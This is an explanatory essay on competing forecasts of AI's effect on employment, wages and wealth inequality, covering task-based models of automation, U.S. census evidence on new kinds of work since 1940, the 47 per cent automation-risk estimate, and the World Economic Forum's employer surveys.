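# Will AI create or destroy jobs, and will it divide people by wealth? The competing forecasts

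## How automation removes jobs and how new ones appear

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer customers' questions, write software and draft documents, work that firms used to pay people to do. Forecasts of the effect on employment range from a net gain of tens of millions of jobs to mass unemployment, and there is also disagreement about whether the economic gains from AI will go mainly to people who are already rich. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) trace worries about machines and work from the Luddites, who smashed stocking frames in 1811, to the economist John Maynard Keynes's warning of technological unemployment in 1930 and the American commissions that debated automation in the mid-20th century.

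In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds of the answers were "uncertain", a quarter were no and fewer than one in ten were yes, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

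Forecasters disagree partly because they count different things. Some count the tasks that AI could do, some count the workers who will lose a job, and others estimate the change in total employment. None of these figures measures changes in pay.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually start from the task, a unit of work such as answering an enquiry. Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that "every job is a bundle of tasks." A radiologist, for example, reads X-rays but also consults with patients and manages staff. A machine usually takes over some of a job's tasks and leaves the rest. A job's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for them.

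What happens to a job exposed to AI depends on how cheaply a firm can separate the tasks AI can do from those it cannot. Garicano, Li and Wu write in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price whole jobs. Exposure alone is therefore an incomplete guide. Luis Garicano gives examples in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's job, and employment of travel agents in the United States is now more than 60 per cent below its dot-com peak. The agents who stayed moved upmarket, and average weekly earnings in the trade rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Customer service has proved harder to split. A firm in Hangzhou had used a specialised AI model for two years and still needed human agents, because a routine call can turn delicate, and one of its managers thought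 that constant switching between AI and people would cost too much.

The effect of automation on employment and pay also depends on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) compares two American clerical occupations that did a lot of routine record-keeping when computers arrived. Software took over accounting clerks' simple bookkeeping and left them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Computers took over the harder part of stock and inventory clerks' work, such as working out prices, and left the counting and stocking, so many more people could do the job. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million over the same period, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

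Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. Where the remaining work demanded more expertise, pay tended to rise and employment to fall. They concede that firms may have needed fewer accounting clerks simply because the clerks became so productive. The growth of online retail must also have increased demand for warehouse workers. Still, two jobs with similar exposure to automation went opposite ways, which is a good reason to distrust any forecast that converts exposure directly into job losses.

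### The three forces in the task model

Much of the research on automation builds on a model that Acemoglu and Restrepo set out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). It treats production as a set of tasks, which firms assign to either people or capital (assets that yield income, such as machines, buildings, shares and data centres). In the model, three forces affect the demand for labour.

Displacement occurs when machines take over tasks that people did, and on its own it always reduces the demand for labour. A productivity effect works against it. Automation lowers costs, so firms sell more at lower prices and customers have money left over for other things, which increases the demand for labour in tasks that machines have not taken. New tasks also appear that people do better than machines, at least at first, and these add to the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement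 effect, and it accounts for a large part of today's American employment.

These forces need not balance in the model. Automation always lowers the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, and it can lower the demand for labour even while productivity rises. New tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to American data and attributed the slower employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

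How much lower prices help employment depends on how much more customers buy in response. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives a simple version of the mathematics. Each worker produces A units, and competition makes the price fall in step with the labour cost per unit. Employment equals the quantity customers buy divided by A. If A rises by 1 per cent, each unit needs 1 per cent less labour and its price falls by 1 per cent. Customers then buy ε per cent more, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, so employment changes by ε − 1 per cent. The industry hires if the elasticity is above 1 and sheds workers if it is below 1.

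Employment in American cotton textiles rose and later fell as the industry automated. In the nineteenth century output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more people. Bessen attributes the later decline to people's needs being largely met. Buyers value a first set of clothes highly and cloth draperies much less, so after prices have fallen for a long time, a further cut adds few sales. Cotton and synthetic weaving employed over 300,000 American production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of that loss.

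### Fifty workers and a thousand enquiries

Suppose fifty workers answer 1,000 enquiries a day, and AI takes over 60 per cent of the work on each one. If the number of enquiries stays the same, twenty workers can handle them, and the other thirty are no longer needed for this work.

Each remaining worker handles fifty enquiries a day, so employment returns to fifty only if the volume grows to 2.5 times its current level, or 2,500 a day. A 50% rise, which most companies would consider enormous, brings the staff back only to thirty. Employment could also return to fifty if volume stayed the same and thirty jobs appeared in new tasks, at the same company or elsewhere, or through a mixture, such as ten jobs from extra volume and twenty from new tasks.

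Bessen's elasticity gives some idea of how hard the figure of 2.5 is to reach. If the AI is free, wages are the company's only other cost, and the company passes on the whole saving, the price of an answered enquiry falls by 60 per cent. An elasticity of 1 then brings 2,500 enquiries and 50 jobs. An elasticity of 0.5 brings about 1,580 enquiries and 32 jobs, and one of 1.5 brings nearly 4,000 enquiries and 79 jobs. But AI is not free, and if its cost means the price falls by only 40 per cent, demand needs an elasticity of about 1.8 to keep all 50 people employed. Demand for customer enquiries seems unlikely to be that elastic, since callers rarely pay for the call and would mostly prefer not to need one. Demand for legal advice or custom software seems more likely to be, since many people and small firms go without these because of the price.

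The arithmetic also assumes that the 60 per cent comes away cleanly from the rest of the job, which it did not in Hangzhou.

Job losses can also come before job gains, because the two arise in different kinds of business. An established software business that uses AI to resolve support tickets already has a product, customers and a queue of tickets, so it can quickly cut the time staff spend on each one. An entrepreneur who uses the same AI to build something new may have a working prototype in a week, but still has to find customers and win approvals before hiring anyone. Esposito and Zhang, who draw this contrast, simulated an economy in which existing products take time to expand. A sudden gain in AI efficiency cut paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once. When the same gain was spread over seven years, hours dipped by only a quarter of a per cent and recovered after about seven years. The long-run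 result in their model depends on how much less people choose to work as they grow richer, so the simulation is better evidence about the order of events than about the long-run level of employment.

### Exposure, displacement, unemployment and pay

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) point out in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* that exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment are separate stages. A system that can do a task may still cost more than the person who does it now. On the day suitable software goes on sale, the fifty workers have an exposure of at least 60 per cent, but none of them has lost a job. Displacement begins when the company buys the software and reorganises the work around it.

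Displaced workers do not always become unemployed. Some may start another job the following week. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) expects that automation may not cause mass unemployment, but will more often force workers to make disruptive moves into new industries that need different skills. Other displaced workers retire early or give up looking for work. The unemployment rate leaves them out because it covers only people who are looking for work. Their exit instead lowers the labour force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

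A company can also keep all its workers and cut their hours. *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an economist's remark that 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. Compared with full employment on a five-day week, both cut total working hours by 40 per cent. The company with the enquiries could keep all fifty workers on a two-day week. Whether they could live on the pay would depend on who received the money that the AI saved.

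Net job growth is the number of jobs created minus the number lost, so a small net change can hide large gains and losses. Esposito and Zhang use American data for 1982 to 1998, when computers were spreading through offices. New firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while firms between one and five years old had a net loss of 0.44 million a year and older firms a net loss of 0.52 million. Total employment therefore grew by about 1.8 million jobs a year even though established employers were shrinking overall. For the AI period, up to the first quarter of 2026, they found no link between an industry's exposure to language models and its job flows, whether from new or existing employers. Either slow adoption or the absence of any effect would produce that result.

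A forecast of stable employment could be correct even if pay fell sharply. The economist Anton Korinek argues in the lecture *The economics of transformative AI* that the number of people who want work is roughly fixed, so when employers want less labour, some workers lose their jobs at first, but the main long-run effect is lower wages. The Clark Center's panel seems to have had something similar in mind. Most of its economists did not commit to a view on unemployment, but more than half agreed that AI would damage the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers.

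In theory, AI can raise or lower wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models the effect of additional AI on wages as (1 − α)s − ρs, the productivity effect minus the displacement effect. The sign depends on whether ρ, which rises with the ease of replacing people with AI, is larger than 1 − α. Wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is below about 3.03, where the two effects cancel. This elasticity measures how readily firms swap one for the other as relative prices change. Under the model's baseline assumptions, wages rise but income still shifts towards the owners of capital.

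### Why work is not a fixed quantity

The crudest argument for mass unemployment assumes that the amount of work is fixed, so any work machines do is lost to people. Economists call this the lump-of-labour fallacy. The cotton mills are a counterexample, because output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold and the number of workers still grew as people bought more cloth. In May 2026 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in the debate because it backs AI companies, centred its case against job-loss forecasts on this fallacy. Fortune (2026) reported that David George, a general partner at the firm, called the idea of an AI "job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy".

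George's argument refutes one bad reason for expecting mass unemployment, but it doesn't show that enough new work will appear in time, or that the people who lost the old work will get it. Autor and Thompson also reject the fallacy, but they still expect trouble because new expertise tends to benefit different people from those whose expertise has lost its value; few displaced factory workers, for example, became programmers.

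It cannot guarantee a good wage either. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, applies this point to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties both gain from trade when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. The principle holds even if AI is better than people at everything, so people could always find useful work if they accepted a low enough wage, but it sets no minimum for that wage. One of the thirty displaced workers could keep answering enquiries by charging no more than the software costs, and would still be counted as employed. Korinek expects competition to pull wages towards the machine's cost wherever a machine can do the whole job. On this account, wages rose over the past two centuries because the number of machines grew faster than the population and human labour stayed scarce.

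### Divides by wealth and by skill

Income is what a household receives over a period, from wages, dividends, rent or benefits. Wealth is what it owns, less what it owes. A newly qualified doctor, for example, may have a high income and no wealth. Most households depend on wages, and Autor and Thompson put labour's share of value added in industrialised countries at roughly 60 per cent. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) observes in *AI and the Economy* that AI disturbs this arrangement because it does the tasks of labour but firms own it, as they own capital.

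If each worker at the enquiry company earns $100 a day, the daily payroll falls from $5,000 to $2,000, saving $3,000. If the AI costs $1,000 a day, that money goes to the AI supplier, which passes it on to shareholders, staff and the owners of data centres. The other $2,000 of savings can go to customers as lower prices, to the company's owners as profit or to the remaining twenty workers as higher pay, depending largely on how strong competition is.

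AI could divide people by wealth in three ways. The first is through ownership of capital. Households with shares in companies that supply or use AI receive part of what used to be wages, while other households do not. The second is through access to good AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Agents run on compute, the computing capacity that AI uses, and compute costs money, so richer people and firms may be able to hire better agents or more of them. The third is through differences in wealth between countries. A rich state can choose to tax the gains and support people who lose their jobs, but a poor one may lose jobs while the profits go abroad. Garicano predicts that AI will not bring mass unemployment, but applies this prediction only to rich economies that can pay for the transition. Autor and Thompson also address their proposals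 to affluent countries, and share Garicano's regret about the others. These divisions need not occur together. Very cheap agents might give almost everyone good access while most of the profit still goes to a small number of shareholders.

AI could also divide people by skill, regardless of their wealth. Autor and Thompson expect AI coding tools to raise the pay of senior software engineers, for whom routine code was a chore, and to lower the pay of juniors, for whom it was their most expert work. A senior engineer who rents and has no savings benefits from AI for now. But if AI later takes over senior work too, that engineer will have no share in the profits, while a retired shop assistant whose pension fund holds technology shares will have one.

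## New kinds of work in the United States since 1940

In the task model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, so any forecast of AI's effect on jobs depends on how many new tasks will appear. The longest record comes from the United States, where the Census Bureau has sorted workers by job title since 1900. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) used this record in *New Frontiers* to trace new work between 1940 and 2018. They estimated that roughly 60 per cent of Americans working in 2018 had a type of job that the census did not list in 1940.

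### How the census records new jobs

Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks match each description to a title in an index. The index holds about 35,000 titles, grouped into several hundred broader occupations. When clerks keep seeing a description that fits no title, managers decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. They added "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. People did these jobs earlier, but too few to justify an entry. The Wright brothers gave their occupation as "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910, and "airplane designer" entered the index four decades later.

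Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and threw out titles that were only rewordings. They did not count "software applications developer", for example, because "software developer" was already listed. The bureau does not publish the number of people with each title, so they estimated it. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, they assumed 5 per cent of its workers had new jobs. By this estimate, 74 per cent of professionals in 2018 worked under titles added since 1940, compared with 46 per cent of production workers.

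That assumption was probably too generous. A follow-up paper by Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, counted people in new jobs directly, using confidential job descriptions that workers wrote in a large government survey between 2011 and 2023. It found that 18.3 per cent of workers had job titles introduced since 1970, while the older method puts the figure at about one in three. Some of the difference arises because the direct count cautiously treats doubtful cases as old work. The direct count starts in 1970, so it cannot replace the estimate of 60 per cent since 1940, but it is a good reason to think that the true figure is lower.

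The bureau also rarely deletes old titles, so the index records the jobs that appeared but not those that vanished. In principle, 60 per cent of workers could have new kinds of job even if total employment had fallen.

### Inventions that add work and inventions that remove it

To find out where new jobs come from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of every ordinary American patent issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. One description, from a government dictionary of occupations, covered the tasks that workers perform. The other used titles from the census index to represent what the occupation produces. The researchers converted each text into numbers representing the meanings of its words, measured how similar the patents were to the descriptions, and kept the closest 15 per cent of matches.

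They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the workers' tasks, because the invention might do those tasks instead. They classed it as augmentation if it resembled the occupation's output, because the invention might improve or extend what the workers offer. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counted as automation for laundry workers. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for beauty workers, a group that includes nail technicians. A patent can count as both, and occupations with many patents of one type tend to have many of the other.

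A 10 per cent increase in an occupation's exposure to augmentation patents was associated with 1.8 per cent faster growth in new job titles over a decade. Exposure to automation patents had no clear association with new titles over the whole period once the researchers accounted for augmentation.

Demand also mattered. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new job titles in the occupations it affected, while changes in the population's age structure brought new titles in work such as practical nursing and housekeeping, where few patents were relevant. Government spending can also lead to new kinds of work. During the Second World War the United States paid for large factories in some counties. Autor and colleagues found that by 1950 the share of workers in new jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in comparable ones, though there had been no difference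 in 1940. The effect is small beside the national share of 7.2 per cent, but much of it seems to have come from people who already lived there.

Autor and colleagues then examined employment as a whole. Inventors may concentrate on occupations that are already growing, which would make patents look more useful to workers than they are, so the researchers used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict the later flow of patents. They estimated that 10 per cent more augmentation raised an occupation's employment growth by about 0.36 percentage points over a decade, and that 10 per cent more automation lowered it by about 0.42 points.

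The balance seems to have worsened for workers. Between 1940 and 1980, 10 per cent more augmentation added 0.52 points per decade and 10 per cent more automation took away 0.28. From 1980 to 2018, the gain was 0.28 points and the loss was 0.51. In a summary of the work, Autor and colleagues write that automation "may be pulling ahead in this race". They are right to be tentative, because the margins of error for the two periods overlap and the estimated loss from automation before 1980 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimates also compare occupations within the same industry, so adding them up would not give the number of jobs the country gained or lost.

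*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that workers' share of American national income fell from 58 per cent in 1981 to 52 per cent in 2016, and that their share of value added in manufacturing fell from 74 to 46 per cent. The task model predicts a falling labour share when automation outpaces new tasks, so these figures are some independent evidence that it did, although trade and other forces may also have contributed to the fall.

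### Who got the new work before and after 1980

Until 1980 new jobs appeared in much the same parts of the economy as old ones. Factories and offices were automating, but factories also needed machinists who could work with numerically controlled tools, and offices needed stenographers, typists and office-machine operators. Most of these jobs were in the middle of the pay range, and many were open to people who had not been to college.

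After 1980, far fewer new jobs appeared in production, clerical work, construction and transport. For workers with degrees, new professional jobs fully offset the decline. Workers without degrees mostly got new jobs in low-paid personal and health services, with a modest increase in professional work. Typists and secretaries had been among the fastest-growing groups before 1980, but few new job titles appeared in their field afterwards, and their relative employment fell sharply.

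The direct counts show the same pattern. In 1950 more than four in ten people in new jobs worked in production or clerical occupations, while in 2011–2023 more than four in ten were professionals or managers. Autor and colleagues found that even within the same occupation, new work went disproportionately to younger and better educated people.

New work also pays slightly more. People with new job titles in 2011–2023 earned about 1.8 per cent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, and the premium was 3.8 per cent where the new job came from a new technology. The premium seems to fade with time. It was about 9 per cent for technology-related jobs that entered the index between 2000 and 2018 and close to zero for those from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think the premium rewards scarce knowledge and disappears as more people acquire it, though they cannot rule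 out that the newest jobs would have paid well anyway.

The American record is good evidence that new work appears, but much weaker evidence that it helps the people who lost their old work. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that new work after 1980 mostly did not create new opportunities for displaced workers without degrees. They give a harsher example from Britain, where weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century. New jobs on the railways, in offices and in new manufacturing industries eventually raised British wages, but long after handloom weavers in 1815 needed them.

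### The forecast that 47 per cent of jobs were at risk

Economists had reason to be wary of forecasts of job losses well before the current AI systems. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations a computer could take over entirely. They then trained a statistical model to predict those answers from nine features of each occupation, including manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The model gave a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 70 per cent, and everyone who worked in them, as high-risk.

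Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected to treating everyone in an occupation alike. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), they used a survey that asked individual workers what they did at work. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, but only 24 per cent of the clerks surveyed worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. They had given shop salespeople a 92 per cent chance, but only 4 per cent of those surveyed worked with neither. Arntz and her co-authors kept the 70 per cent threshold for high risk but assessed each worker separately, and estimated that 9 per cent of American workers were at high risk.

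In a later paper, they isolated the effect of this change by using the same survey for both methods. They got 38 per cent when they assumed that everyone in an occupation did the same tasks and 9 per cent when they let the tasks vary. Most of the gap between the two famous estimates therefore comes from accounting for differences in tasks among people with the same job title.

American payrolls then grew from about 136 million people in 2013 to about 156 million in 2023, while unemployment fell from 7.4 to 3.6 per cent. This growth does not confirm the lower estimate, because 9 per cent of the jobs of 2013 is about 12 million, and payroll totals are not enough to show whether machines took 12 million jobs or none. Both estimates concern what technology could do. Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs automation would remove, and neither team counted the jobs that might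 appear.

The model's assumption that originality protects a job from computers has also become less plausible since then. Acemoglu and colleagues now think AI is likely to automate many creative tasks, including illustration, animation and writing. Low estimates of risk can therefore become outdated as easily as high ones.

### Whether AI will do the new tasks too

The historical case for job creation has a weakness when applied to AI. New tasks gave people work because the machines of the time could not do them, but an AI system that learns from examples might learn a new task soon after people start doing it. The economist Daniel Susskind has described a future in which machines take over an ever larger set of tasks and the labour share falls towards zero. Autor and colleagues accept that the task model allows this. They also cite a case in which much simpler technology displaced workers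 rapidly. When American cities adopted mechanical telephone switching between 1920 and 1940, the number of local operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade.

Employment in new kinds of work could fall even if new tasks keep appearing at the same rate, because machines could take over each task sooner. Suppose that new tasks create work for one million people every year. New tasks would employ thirty million people at any one time if machines took over each task after thirty years, but only three million if machines took over after three. Shorter-lived jobs would also discourage training, because few people will train for two years to do a job that lasts three.

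One answer is that demand can create new human work without new technology, as it did in nursing and personal services. An ageing population, for instance, will want more care. But machines could meet that demand, so the answer is strongest where customers care who does the job, as with a therapist or a sports coach, or where a machine remains more expensive than a person.

Another answer is that somebody has to be responsible for a wrong diagnosis or a badly repaired aircraft. In their model of how firms assign tasks, Banerjee and colleagues include the risks of unreliable work, breaches of regulations and damage to reputation in the cost of AI, so a system with a low running cost can still be more expensive than a person. American law also requires aircraft mechanics without a federal certificate to work under somebody who has one. But responsibility probably protects fewer jobs than it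 seems to, because the law preserves only one job if one certified mechanic can approve the work of ten machines.

Acemoglu and colleagues put most weight on how people design AI. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they consider only technologies that create new tasks to be clearly pro-worker. They illustrate the difference with three imagined AI tools for aircraft maintenance. The first guides an untrained person through each repair, which makes mechanics' training almost worthless and lowers their pay. The second helps trained mechanics tackle harder faults but also lets beginners compete with experienced colleagues. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with few existing workers to undercut. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that such a case is unusual.

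They also argue that AI will more often assist experts than replace them, just as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. An assistant can be useful despite its mistakes, whereas a system that works alone must be almost flawless. This is a reasonable explanation of why firms keep people involved while AI is unreliable. The argument weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes, however, and it includes no estimate of how long that will take.

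There is little evidence from real tools. The electrical company Schneider Electric has an AI assistant that suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports, and it reportedly halved the time engineers spend on the reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no data on wages. With faster reports, the company could equally need fewer engineers, depending on how much extra maintenance its customers buy.

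The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, doubts that anyone can identify pro-worker technologies in advance. Expertise earns a high wage partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people the same abilities makes it less scarce. Gans points out that teaching everyone to read had this effect on the skills of the few who were already literate, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. Gans also notes that an AI teaching aid could lead schools to hire more teachers or let many more people teach well, and it is hard to know which beforehand. This is a fair criticism of the policy, and it also makes the historical argument harder to use as a forecast. Even Acemoglu and his co-authors do not predict that pro-worker AI will prevail. They think firms see more profit in automation and will invest too little in pro-worker AI unless governments change the incentives.

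### Counting the new AI jobs

Data science is the new occupation close to AI with the clearest count. It grew out of the spread of very large datasets, and American statistical agencies first recognised it in 2018. By 2024, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000 a year. They made up about one in every 650 American workers, and most of the occupation's growth cannot be due to the chatbots and agents that arrived after 2022.

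Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, about six times the number of data scientists, and the vast majority were in warehouses and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues regard these jobs as closer to an expansion of existing work than to new work, because the skills were common or easy to learn, which kept pay low. They add that automation now threatens many of these jobs. Building data centres for AI likewise employs electricians and construction workers, but mostly in trades that already exist.

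The census index cannot yet be used to identify jobs that the latest AI systems may have created. It was last updated in 2018, so Autor and colleagues' count for 2011–2023 omits every title that emerged after that. They suggest searching workers' own descriptions for unfamiliar jobs, which would find them earlier than waiting for the bureau to add a title.

Without such a count, it is hard to give a better answer than the one the economist Eric Maskin gave to the Clark Center's poll. Chicago Booth Review quotes him as saying that many jobs will surely go but that "we don't know yet how many new ones will be created." Nearly 70 per cent of the panel agreed that AI would make the returns to education substantially more uncertain. That is a problem for anyone hoping to move into new work, because the people who did so in the past were disproportionately more educated.

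## The World Economic Forum's employer survey

The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, asks large employers how many jobs they expect to add and cut. Its latest survey, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027*, came out on 3 December 2026. It covers more than 1,500 employers, which together have over 24 million workers in 28 industries and 55 economies. The Forum estimates from their answers that employers will create 217 million jobs and displace 128 million between 2027 and 2032, a net gain of 89 million, or 6 per cent of current employment.

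The Forum uses "displaced" more loosely than economists do. Its 128 million covers jobs lost to any of five broad trends: technology, geopolitics, the state of the economy, demographic change, and climate and energy. Machines account for only some of these losses. The Forum bases its estimate on what employers expect to do, while banks such as Goldman Sachs base theirs on task exposure, a measure of what AI could do.

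### From employers' answers to a world total

*The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (World Economic Forum, 2025) explains in its method appendix how the previous edition calculated its totals. The survey targeted companies with at least 500 employees. Each company listed up to five roles in each of four groups. Three were for main roles it expected to grow, shrink or stay the same, and the fourth was for small but strategically important roles that were growing. The company then estimated each group's share of its workforce and how much the growing and shrinking groups would change by 2030. A hospital chain that listed both nurses and software developers as growing main roles would therefore give one growth figure for the two together.

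The Forum turned these answers into a percentage change for each role. Suppose 100 companies name cashiers. Fifty expect to cut the role by 20 per cent, thirty expect no change and twenty expect it to grow by 10 per cent. If cashiers make up a similar share of staff at each company, the average is a fall of 8 per cent. The formula weights answers by the number of respondents and by shares of each workforce, not by headcount, so a company with 600 staff can count for as much as one with 600,000.

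The Forum then multiplied each percentage by the number of people in that role worldwide, using data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. With 50 million cashiers, a fall of 8 per cent means 4 million fewer jobs. The Forum added up the changes across all roles to get the world totals. The ILO data had no breakdown by occupation for China, so the Forum scaled up the figures for other countries, assuming that China has a similar mix of jobs.

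The World Economic Forum excluded roles with too few answers. In 2025 that left 1.18 billion of 2.76 billion employees, and the Forum warned readers to treat its conclusions as "insights on selected segments of the global workforce". If the 2027 edition counts in the same way, a gain of 89 million jobs, equal to 6 per cent of employment, implies a base of about 1.5 billion employees, which is a large part of the world's workforce but not all of it.

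### How much of the gain comes from AI

Employers also identify the trends behind the growth and decline they expect, and the Forum uses their answers to attribute jobs to each trend. AI has the largest gross effect of any trend in the 2027 edition. *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (Gibson, 2026) reports that employers expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace about 18 million. The World Economic Forum puts the net gain at 0.4 million, which differs from the gap between those figures because they are rounded (18.6 million and 18.2 million, for example, would round to 19 and 18). The net gain is less than half of one per cent of the 89 million net new jobs, and a 3 per cent error in either gross figure could turn it into a loss.

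Growing working-age populations contribute far more, a net 11.2 million jobs, and climate and energy trends contribute 10.1 million. Only 24 per cent of employers named growing working-age populations as an important trend, whereas 60 per cent expect AI to affect their organisation's growth. A trend that few employers mention can still add many jobs if it affects very large occupations, because the Forum multiplies each percentage by the number of workers in the role. Jobs for AI specialists are growing fast, but from a small base.

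Jobs that come from population growth are also a poor guide to whether work is getting easier to find. Suppose 95 out of every 100 people who want work have a job. If the number of jobs grows by 6 per cent while the number of people who want one grows by 8 per cent, the Forum would report a net gain in jobs even though unemployment had risen from 5 per cent to nearly 7.

Technology trends together add a net 23 million jobs, with large contributions from cybersecurity and digital infrastructure, according to a Chinese financial news report, CFi.CN's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026). Adding population growth, climate and energy brings the total to about 44 million, half of the 89 million net new jobs forecast. The other half is harder to attribute to particular trends. In 2025 the World Economic Forum wrote that a combination of many trends was behind the growth of some large occupations,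 such as builders, delivery drivers and social workers.

The forecast growth of 89 million jobs therefore comes mostly from causes other than AI, which adds and removes jobs in almost equal numbers. The figure of 0.4 million is not a reliable measure of AI's net effect, because it depends on how managers assign causes. Managers at an electricity company that hires engineers to supply data centres might attribute the new jobs to energy demand, and those at a shop that replaces cashiers with an app might attribute the losses to digital access.

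Employers' views of AI have become less favourable since the previous edition. In 2025 they expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. The expected losses have since doubled, while the expected gains have risen by about 70 per cent. Their views of robots have become more favourable. In 2025 they expected robots and autonomous systems to remove a net 5 million jobs, more than any other technology. *Global labour market to grow by 89m jobs by 2032* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they now expect automation and robotics to add almost 2 million. Robots can hardly have changed that much in two years, so it seems unwise to rely heavily on the figure for any one technology.

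### Why the forecast went from a loss to a gain

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* forecast that employers would create 69 million jobs and cut 83 million by 2027, a net loss of 14 million. The table shows the totals from the last three editions, both as numbers of jobs and as shares of the employees covered. The shares for 2027 are approximate because they are calculated from an implied base of 1.5 billion employees.

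| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2027 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2023–2027 | 2025–2030 | 2027–2032 |
| Employers surveyed | 803 | 1,043 | more than 1,500 |
| Employees covered by the totals | 673 million | 1.18 billion | about 1.5 billion |
| Jobs created | 69 million (10%) | 170 million (14%) | 217 million (about 15%) |
| Jobs lost | 83 million (12%) | 92 million (8%) | 128 million (about 9%) |
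| Net change | −14 million (−2%) | +78 million (+7%) | +89 million (+6%) |

The number of expected job losses rose between the 2023 and 2025 editions, but their share of all jobs fell because the 2025 total covers many more people. Gains and losses together come to between 22 and 23 per cent of jobs in all three editions, so employers have expected about the same amount of upheaval each time. The balance between growth and decline changed after 2023.

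Part of the change comes from farming. The 2025 edition forecast 35 million more farmworkers, almost half of its net gain in jobs. Without them, the net gain would have been 43 million. The Forum attributed the growth in farmworkers mainly to efforts to cut carbon emissions and adapt to climate change. The 2023 edition's main gain in agriculture was about 3 million jobs, especially for operators of farm equipment.

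The questionnaire also changed. In 2023 companies could name up to six growing roles and six shrinking ones, in each case three large and three small and specialised. The 2025 version dropped the group for small shrinking roles and allowed up to five roles in each remaining group, so companies could name ten growing roles but only five shrinking ones. This may have tilted the result upwards, though it is not clear by how much.

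The state of the economy probably mattered too. In 2023, employers expected slow growth, supply shortages and the rising cost of living to destroy more jobs than they created. In 2025, slow growth was the only broad trend they expected to reduce employment, by a net 1 million jobs.

The Forum also became more willing to extrapolate. In 2023 it declined to scale its results beyond 673 million employees, saying this would require unfounded assumptions about the structure of labour markets. In 2025 it made such an assumption about China. This change makes it misleading to compare the raw totals, although a larger base cannot by itself turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain.

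### Checking the forecasts against outcomes

The Forum has checked one of its earlier forecasts, which concerned tasks rather than jobs. In 2020 employers expected machines to do 47 per cent of business tasks within five years. By 2023 machines did 34 per cent, only one percentage point more than in 2020, and the Forum acknowledged that companies were automating more slowly than they had expected. Employers then lowered their forecast to 42 per cent by 2027.

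This result is useful but limited. The Forum compared managers' impressions from different surveys, and different companies answered each time. Most of the period came before generative AI was widely available, so the same delay may not recur. The comparison is now hard to continue because in 2025 the Forum added a third category for tasks that people and machines do together. That year, employers said machines mainly did 22 per cent of tasks, people mainly did 47 per cent, and both did 30 per cent together.

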